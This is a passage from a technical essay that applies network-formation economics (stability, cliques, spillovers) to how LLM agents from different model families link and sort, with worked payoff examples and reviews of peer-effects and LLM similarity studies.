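With two stable networks, stability alone does not predict sorting. *Games on Endogenous Networks* adds a refinement, a test that discards some stable outcomes. It calls a stable outcome "uncoordinated" if agents who start without links can reach it through their own successive adjustments, without jointly switching to a different network.

In the third population, this test selects the separate cliques. The agents start at 4 and 9. Links form within each family, but nobody's effort changes because agents in the same family already work equally hard. The A agents therefore have the same reason to refuse the B agents at every step, whatever order the pairs meet in. The complete network would be stable once formed, but the agents cannot reach it one link at a time.

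The same agents with the same payoffs can therefore end up sorted or fully connected, depending on where they start and whether they revise their links or their efforts first. Suppose a developer opens all ten channels by default, and the A agents begin at 4 and the B agents at 9. If they review their links first, the A agents close their channels to the B agents and the population divides. If they adjust their efforts first, each moves to the average of the effort it would choose alone and its partners' efforts, which is 7 for all five agents. Nobody then wants to close a channel, and further adjustment takes the A agents to 6.5 and the B agents to 7.33. These results assume that agents take others' current efforts as given; agents who anticipate how others will react may choose differently.

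Starting without links does not produce cliques under every similar payoff. Golub and colleagues refuted Bolletta's theorem with a three-student network, and they show that this network can form from no links in two steps, as the highest type links first with the middle type and then with the lowest. Best efforts are averages in that model too, but a link's value there depends on how many other links a student has, which is not the case here.

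Evidence also suggests that people do not form networks one pair at a time. In *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark to social groups of about seven. Being in the same group made two students 32 percentage points more likely to form a link, from a baseline of 9%. Almost all of this effect came from triadic closure, in which two people connect because they share a contact. The refinement omits triadic closure because each pair in it considers only the two agents' efforts. If agents also introduce their partners to one another, a few early links between or within families could multiply.

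### Weaker spillovers and larger populations

So far, a partner's effort has counted in full. Now let the value of a link be α·s·r − s²/2, where α, the strength of the spillover, lies between 0 and 1. Two agents accept a link only if neither works more than 2α times as hard as the other. At α = 0.7 this limit is a ratio of 1.4, and at α = 0.5 only agents with exactly equal efforts link. Below 0.5, no two agents with positive effort link. Propositions 1 and 2 of *Games on Endogenous Networks* cover spillover strength and population size in general, but small examples are enough to show how they work.

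Populations divide more easily when spillovers are weaker. In the first population (two B, two C and one A agent), only the complete network is stable when spillovers are at full strength. At α = 0.7, C agents refuse links with B agents and the A agent refuses links with C agents, because 6 is 1.5 times 4 and 9 is 1.5 times 6. The population can then split into three groups, with the B agents working at about 3.08, the C agents at 4.62 and the A agent at 9. An intermediate type can be acceptable to both A and B only if α is at least 0.75.

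At α = 1, the complete network is stable for any number of agents, whatever their privately optimal efforts. Even two agents who would work at 1 and 100 alone will keep a link once they have one, because their efforts while linked are 34 and 67. A difference in training can therefore allow sorting at α = 1 but cannot guarantee it. In the third population, the complete network remains stable until α falls to about 0.68. Below that, the A agents drop the B agents even after everyone has adjusted their efforts.

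When α is below 1, agents also work less the more partners they have. At α = 0.9, two linked B agents work at 3.64 each, compared with 4 alone. This breaks the conformity condition, so Proposition 3 no longer applies and we have to check each division directly. Whether a clique accepts outsiders now depends partly on its size. At α = 0.9, three A agents in a clique work at 7.5, which is above the limit of 1.8 × 3.64 ≈ 6.55, so they refuse the pair of B agents. Five A agents in a clique work at 6.43, which is below the limit, so they accept.

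A larger population therefore makes the complete network somewhat easier to sustain, but it also allows divisions that a smaller population would not. At α = 0.67, the third population cannot sustain the complete network, but a population with twice as many agents of each family can. At α = 0.8, identical agents who would work at 9 alone work at 5 in a clique of five. A sixth identical agent with no links refuses to link with any of them, because 9 is more than 1.6 times 5. Six copies of one model could therefore settle into a network that leaves one copy out, though the complete network of six is also stable.

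### The experiment behind the example

The example was built to explain a surprising result from the US Air Force Academy. First-year students there live, eat and study in squadrons, each with about 30 first-years, and have little contact with first-years in other squadrons. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used data from years when the Academy had assigned students to squadrons at random. Students in the bottom third by predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. Their grade point average was about 0.046 higher when the share of such peers was 10 percentage points higher.

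They then tried to put this finding to use. The classes entering in 2007 and 2008 had 1,314 and 1,391 students. Half of each class went into 20 randomly composed squadrons. For the other half, an algorithm composed 20 squadrons so as to give the weakest students as many peers with high verbal scores as possible. It did this by putting weak and strong students together and moving most of the middle students into squadrons of their own. The effects on grade point average were not the expected ones:

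| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The loss for the bottom third was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but chance is a poor explanation for the gap between this loss and the prediction. The effect on these students was negative in only 39 of 1,000 simulated experiments that assumed the original estimates were right.

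The three populations of five show the same surprise. When an A agent replaces a C agent in the first population, the B agents' effort in the stable outcome rises from 5.5 to 6. Replacing the remaining C agent lowers their effort to 4 if the third population divides, although someone who had seen only the first two populations would expect it to rise again, to 6.5. The drop comes from removing the last intermediate agent, and nothing in the earlier data indicates that it will happen.

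Carrell and colleagues also asked students to name up to five study partners and five friends from their first year. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. Picking partners at random would have produced 12.5 points of this difference, because the designed squadrons contained more weak students. The other 4.6 points reflect students' choices. For friends, choice accounted for about 7 points of a 20-point difference. Strong students also avoided weak ones more in the designed squadrons than in the random ones.

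This is evidence of homophily and a fairly modest increase in it, but not of separate cliques. Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and they were recalling partners from a year or more before. The survey also doesn't show who turned down whom, so it can't distinguish between two explanations that would produce the same lists of study partners. Carrell and colleagues interpret the pattern as an attraction between students of the same type, while in the model weak students would gladly work with strong ones but are refused.

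Carrell and colleagues also could not rule out that middle students help weak ones directly, in which case removing them would harm weak students even without sorting. In the earlier data, some squadrons had few middle students by chance, and their weak students did no worse than those elsewhere. This counts somewhat against both explanations, though "few" meant fewer than six, and in the model even one intermediate agent can hold a group together.

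The original estimates may also have been off because they assume that every member of a squadron influences every other equally. Marray (2024), in *Estimating Spillover Effects from Sampled Connections*, argues that they therefore miscount study partnerships between strong and weak students, and that this can help explain the gap between prediction and result. Marray's figures come from a survey at Caltech, where partnerships between students in the upper and lower halves of the grade distribution were about 36% more common than the groups' sizes would imply. Cadets may choose partners differently. But Griffith (2024), in *Random Assignment with Nonrandom Peers*, writes that attempts to exploit peer effects by reassigning people have often fallen short, as the Academy's did, because people choose their own peers within the groups they are given.

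The human evidence gives less support to the example's other lesson, that sorting hurts everyone. In *Ability Peer Effects in University*, Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2017) randomly assigned economics students to tutorial groups with widely varying mixes of ability. From their estimates, they calculated that students of low and medium ability would gain about 0.19 standard deviations in achievement if the university sorted everyone into three ability levels instead of mixing them. In the model, by contrast, the careless agents lose most from separation.

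## Checking the payoffs: when cliques or stable networks fail to appear

The calculations so far started from a payoff formula. Someone studying a real group of LLM agents has to start from the scoring rules, budgets and instructions the developer set, and work out what they imply about links. Small differences in these rules can replace cliques with a hub, or leave the agents with no stable network.

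### Finding which case a system falls in

A system falls into one of the four cases depending on whether a link becomes more or less valuable as the partner's effort rises (positive or negative spillovers), and whether it becomes more or less valuable as the agent's own effort rises (complements or substitutes).

Watching whether agents work harder once they have a link is easier than making the second comparison, but it can give the wrong answer. With the audit payoff used above, where a link is worth s·r − s²/2, a Family B agent that works at 4 alone raises its effort to 6.5 when it links with a partner working at 9. That looks like complements, but the payoff is a case of substitutes, because working harder makes an agent choosier about partners. A better test uses instructions to hold an agent's effort at several levels and finds which partners are worth having at each.

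Developers often limit or charge for the tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model reads and writes. If an agent needs the same tokens for checking its own work and for reading its partners' results, a channel is a greater burden on an agent that checks a lot. Checking and channels are then substitutes, and cliques form if careful partners are also more useful.

If the developer deducts a fixed amount k for reading a partner's results, a link to a partner working at r is worth r − k, whatever the agent's own effort. With k = 5, three agents working at 9 all link with one another. Two careless agents working at 4 have no links and don't form a clique of their own, because a link to either of them is worth −1.

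The theorem doesn't apply when there is a hard cap on tokens, because one channel may use up the tokens that another needs. Suppose six equally careful agents each have enough tokens for two channels. They can settle into a ring, with each agent linked to its two neighbours. The ring is stable because no agent has the tokens to add a channel or gains by closing one, but no three agents in it are all linked to each other.

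**Shared credit.** When two linked agents share credit for their work, a harder-working partner usually helps, so spillovers are positive. The second comparison depends on how they share it. Take three agents whose efforts stay at 8, 4 and 2, and compare two rules:

| Rule | Value of a link to an agent at s with a partner at r | Links that form |
|---|---|---|
| Partners split their credit equally, with a bonus of 1.5 each for cross-checking | 1.5 + (r − s)/2 | 4–2 only |
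| Credit is the product of the two efforts, and a channel costs 15 | s·r − 15 | 8–4 and 8–2 |

The hardest worker loses credit to any partner under the equal split, so it refuses to link with either of the other agents. Under the product rule, it gains the most from links and becomes a hub.

**Ranking against peers.** A leaderboard of all agents does not by itself affect links, because an agent's rank is the same whoever its partners are. Ranking each agent only against its partners is the other case that produces cliques, as in the earlier example where a developer deducts points whenever a partner's output is higher. The size of the penalty determines how finely the cliques divide. Suppose a channel is worth 2 points and an agent loses 3 points for each partner with higher output. The less productive agent in any unequal pair then refuses the link, so only agents with equal output link.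 If the penalty is half the difference in output, agents accept partners whose output is up to 4 points higher than their own.

Some systems fit none of the four cases. If careful agents write reports too long to be worth reading, an agent might accept partners with efforts between 3 and 7 and refuse those above or below that range. Spillovers are then neither consistently positive nor consistently negative, so the theorem does not apply.

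### When no network is stable

A system can meet the conditions for cliques and still have no stable network. The general existence result in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, Proposition 4, covers only the two cases that lead to nested split graphs, where changes can reinforce one another. In the case of positive spillovers and complements, suppose that agents never respond to a new link or a harder-working partner by working less. If everyone starts with no links and the lowest effort, each new link can only raise efforts, and higher efforts can only make links more acceptable. No step undoes an earlier one, so the process comes to rest. The same argument works for negative spillovers and substitutes if the scale of the action is reversed.

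In the clique cases, an agent that works harder becomes more attractive but also choosier, so a change in effort can open some links and close others. *Games on Endogenous Networks* gives an example in which two agents cycle without settling. Such a cycle occurs if two identical agents each get 5s − ½s² from their own effort s, and a link to a partner with effort r adds 2r − s − 4.5. Without a link, each agent does best at an effort of 5, where a link would add 0.5 to each agent's payoff, so they form one. Once linked, each does best by reducing its effort to 4, where the link lowers each payoff by 0.5, so they drop it and return to 5.

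1. With no link, each agent works at 5. A link would be worth 10 − 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 to each, so they open one.
2. The link takes up time, which lowers each agent's best effort to 4.
3. At these efforts the link is worth 8 − 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 to each, so they close it.
4. Without the link, each goes back to working at 5, and the cycle starts again.

No outcome is stable, because the only optimal effort is 4 with the link and 5 without it. Someone who observed these agents only once could mistake the presence or absence of a link for a lasting arrangement.

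The example is consistent with Proposition 3, which guarantees a stable division into natural cliques when payoffs show a weak preference for conformity. The two agents form a natural clique, since they accept each other at effort 5, but their payoffs don't meet the conformity condition. Under that condition, an agent whose privately optimal effort is 5 stays at 5 when its only partner also works at 5. The link would last if these agents stayed at 5, but they drop to 4.

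Allowing channels to be partly open also removes the cycle. Suppose a channel open to degree x gives each agent x times the link's value and lowers its best effort by x. At x = 0.5 both agents work at 4.5, and the link's value is 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, so neither wants to open the channel further or close it. *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks* proves that stable networks exist whenever links can vary in strength and payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave (roughly, they have no separate peaks). The proof extends to agents who also choose actions. LLM agents that can decide how much to read from each partner may therefore reach a stable network where agents with on-off channels would not.

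For agents who choose only links, a cycle is the only alternative to a stable network. Hellmann (2009) sets out Jackson and Watts's argument for this in *Convexity and Complementarity in Network Formation*. If agents start from any network and make one change at a time, each of which benefits whoever makes it, they must either reach a stable network or end up in a set of networks that they keep moving around in and cannot leave, because the number of possible networks is finite. Jackson and Watts showed that cycles are impossible if a single score for the whole network rises with every such change. Hellmann considers this a strong requirement. One version of it requires every link to benefit both of its agents or neither, which fails whenever a careless agent wants a careful partner and the careful agent refuses.

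Hellmann's own condition requires that an agent's links never become less valuable when it adds another link or when other agents link to each other. If this holds, then once the agents reach a network in which nobody wants to drop a link, they will only add links, and they must eventually stop.

This guarantee disappears if additional links lower the value of existing ones. In a three-agent example of Hellmann's, two agents with a channel get 2 each and the third gets 1. When a second channel opens, the agent in the middle gets 3, its new partner gets 2 and its old partner gets 0. Suppose A1 and A3 start with a channel. A2 links with A3, which leaves A1 with 0, so A1 drops its channel to A3 to raise its payoff to 1. Next A1 links with A2, and A3 drops its channel to A2 for the same reason. Then A3 links with A1, and A2 drops its channel to A1, which restores the original network. Agents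 that divide a fixed amount of attention between partners could behave like this.

The payoff form in the clique theorem rules out this cycle. If efforts are fixed, each link's value depends only on the efforts of the two agents it connects, so opening every link that both agents accept gives a stable network. Under these payoffs, a cycle can arise only if agents change their effort in response to their links.

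### Agents who match their partners' average

Conformity alone is not enough to produce cliques. *A model of peer effects in school* (Bolletta, 2021) studies students whose best effort is an average of their own type and their partners' average effort, which satisfies the conformity condition. Bolletta claimed to characterise the stable networks and to explain what happened at the US Air Force Academy, but as mentioned above, the claim about cliques is false. This matters here because an LLM agent that blends its partners' reports into one summary may also respond to their average.

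In Bolletta's model, agent i with type tᵢ and dᵢ partners gets

uᵢ = (1 − w)tᵢsᵢ − ½sᵢ² + Σⱼ (f + w·sᵢsⱼ/dᵢ), where the sum runs over i's partners j.

Here f is the fixed benefit of a link and w is the weight the agent puts on its partners. Because the formula divides by dᵢ, a new partner reduces the influence of the others, so a poor partner does the most harm to an agent whose current partners are good.

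Suppose three agents work at effort levels of 10, 8 and 2, and the first two are linked. If the top agent adds the lowest as a partner, the average effort of its partners falls from 8 to 5. If the middle agent does the same, its partners' average falls further, from 10 to 6, because its only current partner is the top agent. The top agent may therefore accept the lowest while the middle agent refuses.

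This happens, for example, if w = 0.1, f = 3.1 and the types are about 10.56, 7.78 and 1.11. When the top agent has links to both of the others, their best efforts are exactly 10, 8 and 2. The link with the lowest agent is worth 3.1 − 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 0.1 to the top agent and would be worth 3.1 − 0.1 × 8 × 4 = −0.1 to the middle agent. The network is stable without the link between the middle and lowest agents that the clique claim requires. It is also stable if agents anticipate how everyone's effort will adjust after a change, as Bolletta assumed. The middle agent's payoff would fall from 35.10 to about 35.02 if it accepted a link with the lowest agent, and the top agent's would fall from 56.20 to about 56.18 if it dropped its link with the lowest agent.

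Bolletta's proof also relied on a lemma that everyone gains more from a partner of higher type. Golub and colleagues refuted it with the example described earlier, in which a newcomer to a network of four agents would get a payoff of about 195 by linking with a lower type that works harder, and 187.5 by linking with the higher type. The lemma fails whether the newcomer predicts how efforts will adjust or considers only current efforts. An agent that chose partners by what it knew of their training could therefore choose the wrong one.

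Dilution also makes large groups more open to outsiders. Suppose Family A agents work at 9 and Family B agents at 4, each family forms its own clique, w is 0.1 and f is 1. In a clique of three, an A agent has two partners. Adding a B agent would lower its partners' average by 5/3, so the link is worth 1 − 0.1 × 9 × 5/3 = −0.5 to the A agent, who refuses. In a clique of five, the average would fall by only 1, so the link is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the A agent accepts. An experiment with a handful of agents might find separation that would disappear in a larger group.

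### Agents who compare themselves with their partners

In the status model described earlier, comparison with partners can divide even identical agents into cliques. A link is worth 1 minus δ for each unit by which the partner is ahead, and each extra member raises by δ the highest action a clique can sustain.

Suppose δ, the strength of the status concern, is 1.1, and every clique acts at its highest sustainable level. If two cliques differ in size by one member, a link between them is worth 1 − 1.1 × 1.1 = −0.21 to the less active agent, so that agent refuses it. Cliques of equal size act at the same level, so their members would gain 1 from each link between them, and the cliques merge. Six identical agents therefore have four stable divisions of this kind, with clique sizes of: six; five and one; four and two; and three, two and one.

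With a weaker status concern of 0.5, only the clique of six remains stable. Even in the division into five and one, the single agent is only 2 below the others, so a link is worth 0 to it and 1 to its partner. Because one agent gains and the other loses nothing, pairwise stability requires the link to form.

If cliques need not act at their highest sustainable level, two cliques of three are also possible at δ = 1.1. One could act at b, the action each agent would choose alone, and the other at b + 2.2. Members of the first would refuse links with the second because each link would be worth 1 − 1.1 × 2.2 = −1.42 to them. The two cliques would differ only in their actions, which each clique sustains by itself. An experimenter who finds cliques in a mixed population should therefore run the same experiment with copies of a single model. If the copies also form cliques, the cliques in the mixed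 population are, on their own, weak evidence that differences in training caused the division.

A different model of comparison predicts complete segregation in every stable network. In *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (Langtry 2022), agents choose how much to consume and how strong to make each link, and they care about how far their consumption exceeds a weighted sum of their partners' consumption. A stronger link brings benefits but also makes the partner's consumption harder to keep up with. Langtry proves that two agents link only if they get exactly the same benefit per unit of link strength. Agents for whom this benefit is too small have no links.

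For example, suppose the benefit of being ahead is the square root of the lead, and each unit of consumption lowers an agent's payoff by ½. An agent with no links would then consume 1. Now suppose two agents get a benefit of 1 per unit of link strength and two others get a benefit of 2. Each unit of link strength with a partner who consumes y also lowers an agent's payoff by ½y, because the agent must consume y more to stay as far ahead. The two low-benefit agents therefore strengthen their link until each consumes 2, at a strength of ½. The two high-benefit agents strengthen theirs until each consumes 4, at a strength of ¾. The high-benefit agents would still gain from linking with the low-benefit agents, who are easier to keep ahead of. But a low-benefit agent would refuse, because each unit of such a link would add 1 to its payoff and subtract 2.

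The agents here segregate by how much they benefit from links, and all four would behave identically if left alone. Langtry's result therefore predicts sorting by model family only if the families differ in how much they gain from partners. It also rules out links between groups but doesn't require every agent in a group to link to every other, so six agents with the same benefit could form three separate pairs.

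The model predicts complete segregation because agents can adjust the strength of each link. Each agent strengthens its links until it would gain nothing from strengthening them further, and then it won't accept a partner even slightly more active than itself. When links can only be open or closed, an agent may gain enough from a link to accept a somewhat more active partner. Langtry calls the model a stylised benchmark and does not expect such complete segregation in practice, partly because people can't choose their families or all their co-workers.

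### When results travel through go-betweens

LLM agents can pass on what they receive, so a single channel to another group may give access to everything that group finds. The clique theorem leaves out this benefit. Bjerre-Nielsen (2020) includes it in *Assortative matching with network spillovers* and works out when sorting still occurs.

Each agent in this model has a fixed type and can have only a limited number of partners. Links always have positive value, and pairing like with like produces more total value than mixing types. An indirect connection of any length is worth a fraction δ of a direct link between the same two agents. Two agents who form a link can drop other partners at the same time, and one can compensate the other.

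Bjerre-Nielsen proves that sorted networks, in which agents link only with their own type, are stable when δ is below a threshold. In that case, if there are only two types and each has more members than an agent can have partners, every stable network is sorted. Above the threshold, no sorted network is stable, because two agents of different types gain if each drops a partner of their own type and they link with each other.

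Suppose a direct link is worth the product of the two agents' types to each of them. Agents in Family A have type 9, and agents in Family B have type 4. With three agents per family and room for two partners each, a sorted network consists of two triangles, one per family. By Bjerre-Nielsen's formula, the triangles are stable only if results lose at least roughly 90% of their value when they arrive indirectly. With thirty agents per family, the required loss rises to about 99%, because a single link between the families then gives access to thirty agents. LLM agents can forward a partner's text word for word, so the actual loss may often be much smaller, which makes sorting less likely.

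Even when the triangles are stable, they may not produce the most total value. Above a δ of about 0.07, a ring through all six agents produces more. At 0.09, the ring produces about 595 and the triangles 582, but no pair of agents gains enough to start the change, because much of the benefit goes to the other four. Bjerre-Nielsen shows that someone in charge can fix this by paying agents to open two channels between the triangles.

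The sorting in this model depends on the limit on partners. If each of the six agents could have five partners, the only stable network would be the complete one. Sorted agents also need not form cliques. For example, ten agents of one type with room for two partners each would form a ring. A developer who caps the number of channels may therefore see agents divide by family without forming the cliques the theorem describes.

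### Built-in preferences and complementary skills

The clique theorem assumes that an agent values partners equally if they exert the same effort. If agents directly favour their own family, whether they separate depends on what links cost. *Network Creation with Homophilic Agents* (Bullinger, Lenzner and Melnichenko, 2022) models agents who bear a cost for links and also want to be close to everyone else in the network. In one version, each link costs an agent with m partners of its own type α(1 + 1/(m + 1)), so the cost per link falls as the agent gains such partners. Each step between the agent and any other agent adds 1 to its cost.

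With three agents from each family, the complete network is the only stable one when α is below 0.75. An agent with two partners from its own family would gain 4α/3 by dropping a partner from the other family, but lose 1 because that partner would then be one step further away. At α = 0.7 the gain is about 0.93, so the agent keeps the link.

When α is between 0.75 and 1, each family forms a clique in every stable network, and each agent has exactly one partner in the other family. Two-thirds of the links are then within families, so the network shows homophily, but the groups are not separate. At higher values of α, many kinds of network can be stable. In simulations by Bullinger and colleagues, a network's final segregation at these higher values depended heavily on its initial segregation.

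Agents may also have reasons to prefer partners unlike themselves. For example, two models with the same training may overlook the same errors, and a second opinion from another family is then worth more. Darpö, Domínguez and Martín-Rodríguez (2020), in *Stable Research Networks with Bargaining and Heterogeneous Costs*, study a similar situation among researchers who are either theorists or empiricists. Communication costs less between researchers of the same type, but projects that need both skills cost less when a theorist and an empiricist work together. A mixed link costs less overall when the saving on the project exceeds the extra cost of communication. Linked researchers bargain over how to split each project's funding.

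When links within a type are cheaper overall, each connected part of a stable network must be a pair, a line of three or a ring with an odd number of members. When links between types are cheaper, other shapes can also be stable, including stars in which no two researchers of the same type are linked.

When one theorist is linked to three empiricists, the theorist has three possible partners and each empiricist has only one, so the theorist gets three-quarters of the funding for any project and the empiricist gets a quarter. Two empiricists could each raise their share to a half by linking with each other, because they would no longer depend on the theorist, but they won't if the link would cost each of them more than the extra quarter of the funding. If links with the theorist are also cheap enough for everyone to keep, this star-shaped network is stable.

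If an auditing team's Family A models were good at finding suspicious entries, its Family B models were good at tracing their causes, and every case needed both, the theory would predict links mainly between families. Developers may well mix models because they have different strengths, so anyone applying the clique theorem first needs to check whether the task rewards similar or complementary partners.

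## Checking whether similar training produces similar behaviour

In the clique theorem, agents are grouped by their actions, so the theorem predicts a division by model family only if, when working alone, agents from the same family choose similar actions and agents from different families choose different ones.

With the link value used earlier, 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ, each family is a natural clique only if efforts differ by at most 3 within each family and by more than 3 between any two members of different families. Families whose average efforts are more than 3 apart can still fail this test. Suppose Family A's agents (A1, A2 and A3) work at 9, 8 and 6.5 when alone, and Family B's (B1, B2 and B3) at 4, 3 and 2. The averages are almost 5 apart, but A3 and B1 are only 2.5 apart and accept each other, while A1 refuses B1. The types therefore do not form natural cliques, and if links leave efforts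 unchanged, a link between A3 and B1 joins the two families.

Most available studies measure whether models give the same answers. This is only indirect evidence about type, because two agents can make identical mistakes even when one checks far more than the other, and equally careful agents can make different mistakes.

### Agreement within and across families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Some wrong answers may be more plausible than others, which could explain the agreement, but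 the models' errors are correlated whatever the cause.

Two models from the same company agreed only 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first collection, and 2.2 points more often in the second, after allowing for accuracy and, in the first, for shared architecture and other features. In the second collection, accuracy mattered much more than company: two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed an estimated 13.5 points more often than two average models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

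Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a clearer family effect. They had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity using simple classifiers called probes. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them with one kind of probe, and 0.42 and 0.35 with another. But two models from the same family accepted the same false statement about as often as two from different families did. The rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first kind of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second.

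How often two models accept the same false statement depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts a share p of false statements and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a given false statement with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.15, this is 6.8% for a correlation of 0.36 and 5.6% for 0.26. Raising p to 0.25 while keeping the lower correlation gives 11.1%. A model's error rate is also closer than the correlation to a type in the theorem's sense, because it is a trait of one agent and runs from low to high.

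Open-ended tasks leave more room for families to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

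These scores overstate how alike the models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even answers expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river.

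*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of creative answers within and across model families. Wenger and Kenett asked models and 102 people to list creative uses for everyday objects, then measured the distance in meaning between answers. The average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models from different developers. In a further test with more objects, the average was almost the same between models from different developers (0.445) as between models in Meta's Llama family (0.441). That test had little power to detect a small family effect, however, and Wenger and Kenett see signs of one in the distribution of the distances.

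The differences between developers may also be shrinking. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that, across three years of models, the average distance between different providers' answers to this kind of test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The distance fell much more slowly on a broader set of requests.

### Similar choices in games

The action in the theorem is a choice that affects other agents, so experiments with games resemble it more closely. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city or a colour. Some instructions asked only for a valid answer, while others offered a reward for matching another player's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

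| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies of one model are clearly more alike than different models are. But a family usually contains several models, and the middle column mixes pairs of models from the same developer with pairs from different developers.

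Models from the same developer can behave very differently. When told to differ, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, which spans almost the whole range of the 16 models. Training method separates the models better than developer does. All ten models that reason step by step before answering matched their copies at most 26% of the time, while the other six did so at least 28% of the time.

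A model's family can also be unclear. Some of the DeepSeek models in the experiment were built on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, so they could be grouped with DeepSeek's other models or with the models they were built on.

In another game, one model behaved clearly differently from all the others, including a newer model from the same developer. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Eight models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, defected almost every time, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o often cooperated. The eight models stopped behaving alike once their instructions mentioned how similar the two players were.

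If agents from all families would choose nearly the same action when acting alone, and links between them are worth having, the theory predicts one clique containing all the agents.

None of these experiments measured how much checking an agent does, and models from different developers may differ more in this than in their answers. One company might train its models to save tokens and another to recalculate everything. Researchers could measure this by giving each agent the audit to do alone and counting the figures it recalculates.

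### How prompts and tools can divide a family

Agents from one family may also fail to behave alike, because developers give them different instructions. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, the prompt sometimes mattered more than the model. Besides telling models to differ from another player, they tried a second prompt, which told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Comparing answers within and across the two prompts gives these rates of agreement:

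| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to differ | 26% | 8% |
| One told to differ, one told to pick at random | 4% | 3% |

Two copies of a model with different prompts agreed less often than two different models with the same prompt. This is an extreme case, since a random choice is unlikely to match anything. A milder change, adding an instruction to think thoroughly when giving any valid answer, reduced agreement between copies from 57% to 45%. Replacing one copy with a different model, without that instruction, reduced it from 57% to 35%.

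Prompts can also change how alike families look. Wenger and Kenett varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before its task. With "You are a helpful assistant", the average distance between answers from different developers' models was 0.459. Demanding bold and original answers raised it to 0.576, and demanding bland ones raised it to 0.492. Two families that seem alike under a default prompt may therefore differ once their models are given specialised roles.

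Tools can have a similar effect by changing how hard an action is. Suppose an agent's payoff from working alone is 4s − ½s², so its best effort is 4. A tool that makes checking half as hard changes the payoff to 4s − ¼s² and raises the best effort to 8. If a link is worth 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ to agent i, a copy with the tool would refuse to link with a copy without it, because the link would be worth 3 + 4 − 8 = −1.

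If a developer makes all Family A agents reviewers and all Family B agents drafters, the network may divide by family because of the roles. Swapping the roles, or giving each role to agents of both families, would show whether training has a separate effect.

### When copies change one another's behaviour

Even an accurate measurement of what agents do alone may not predict what they do together. Proposition 3 addresses this by assuming a weak preference for conformity, which keeps an agent's best action within the range spanned by its privately optimal action and its partners' actions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this assumption from groups in which every agent is a copy of the same model.

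The agents played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the results from its last five meetings. The agents got no reward for agreement across the whole group, but most groups settled on one word.

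Calling a model at every step would require too many queries for large groups, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings, then simulated groups using these probabilities. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on 11 pairs of words, and took each model's choice before any meeting as its individual preference.

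In groups of 24 GPT-4o or Llama agents, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. Both models preferred "Mexican" to "American" when alone, and interaction strengthened that preference. Neither model had a preference between "White" and "African" when alone, but their groups tended to settle on "African". Both models preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

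The effects depended on group size. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all runs with 1,000. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more.

A simplified model shows how a reversal can become more likely as a group grows. Suppose each agent starts with word X with probability 0.6 and word Y with probability 0.4. When two agents choose different words, the agent that chose X switches to Y with probability 0.5, and the agent that chose Y switches to X with probability 0.2. Y then gains a user with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and loses one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A group of N agents eventually agrees on Y with probability

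(1 − 0.7ᴺ)/(1 − 0.25ᴺ).

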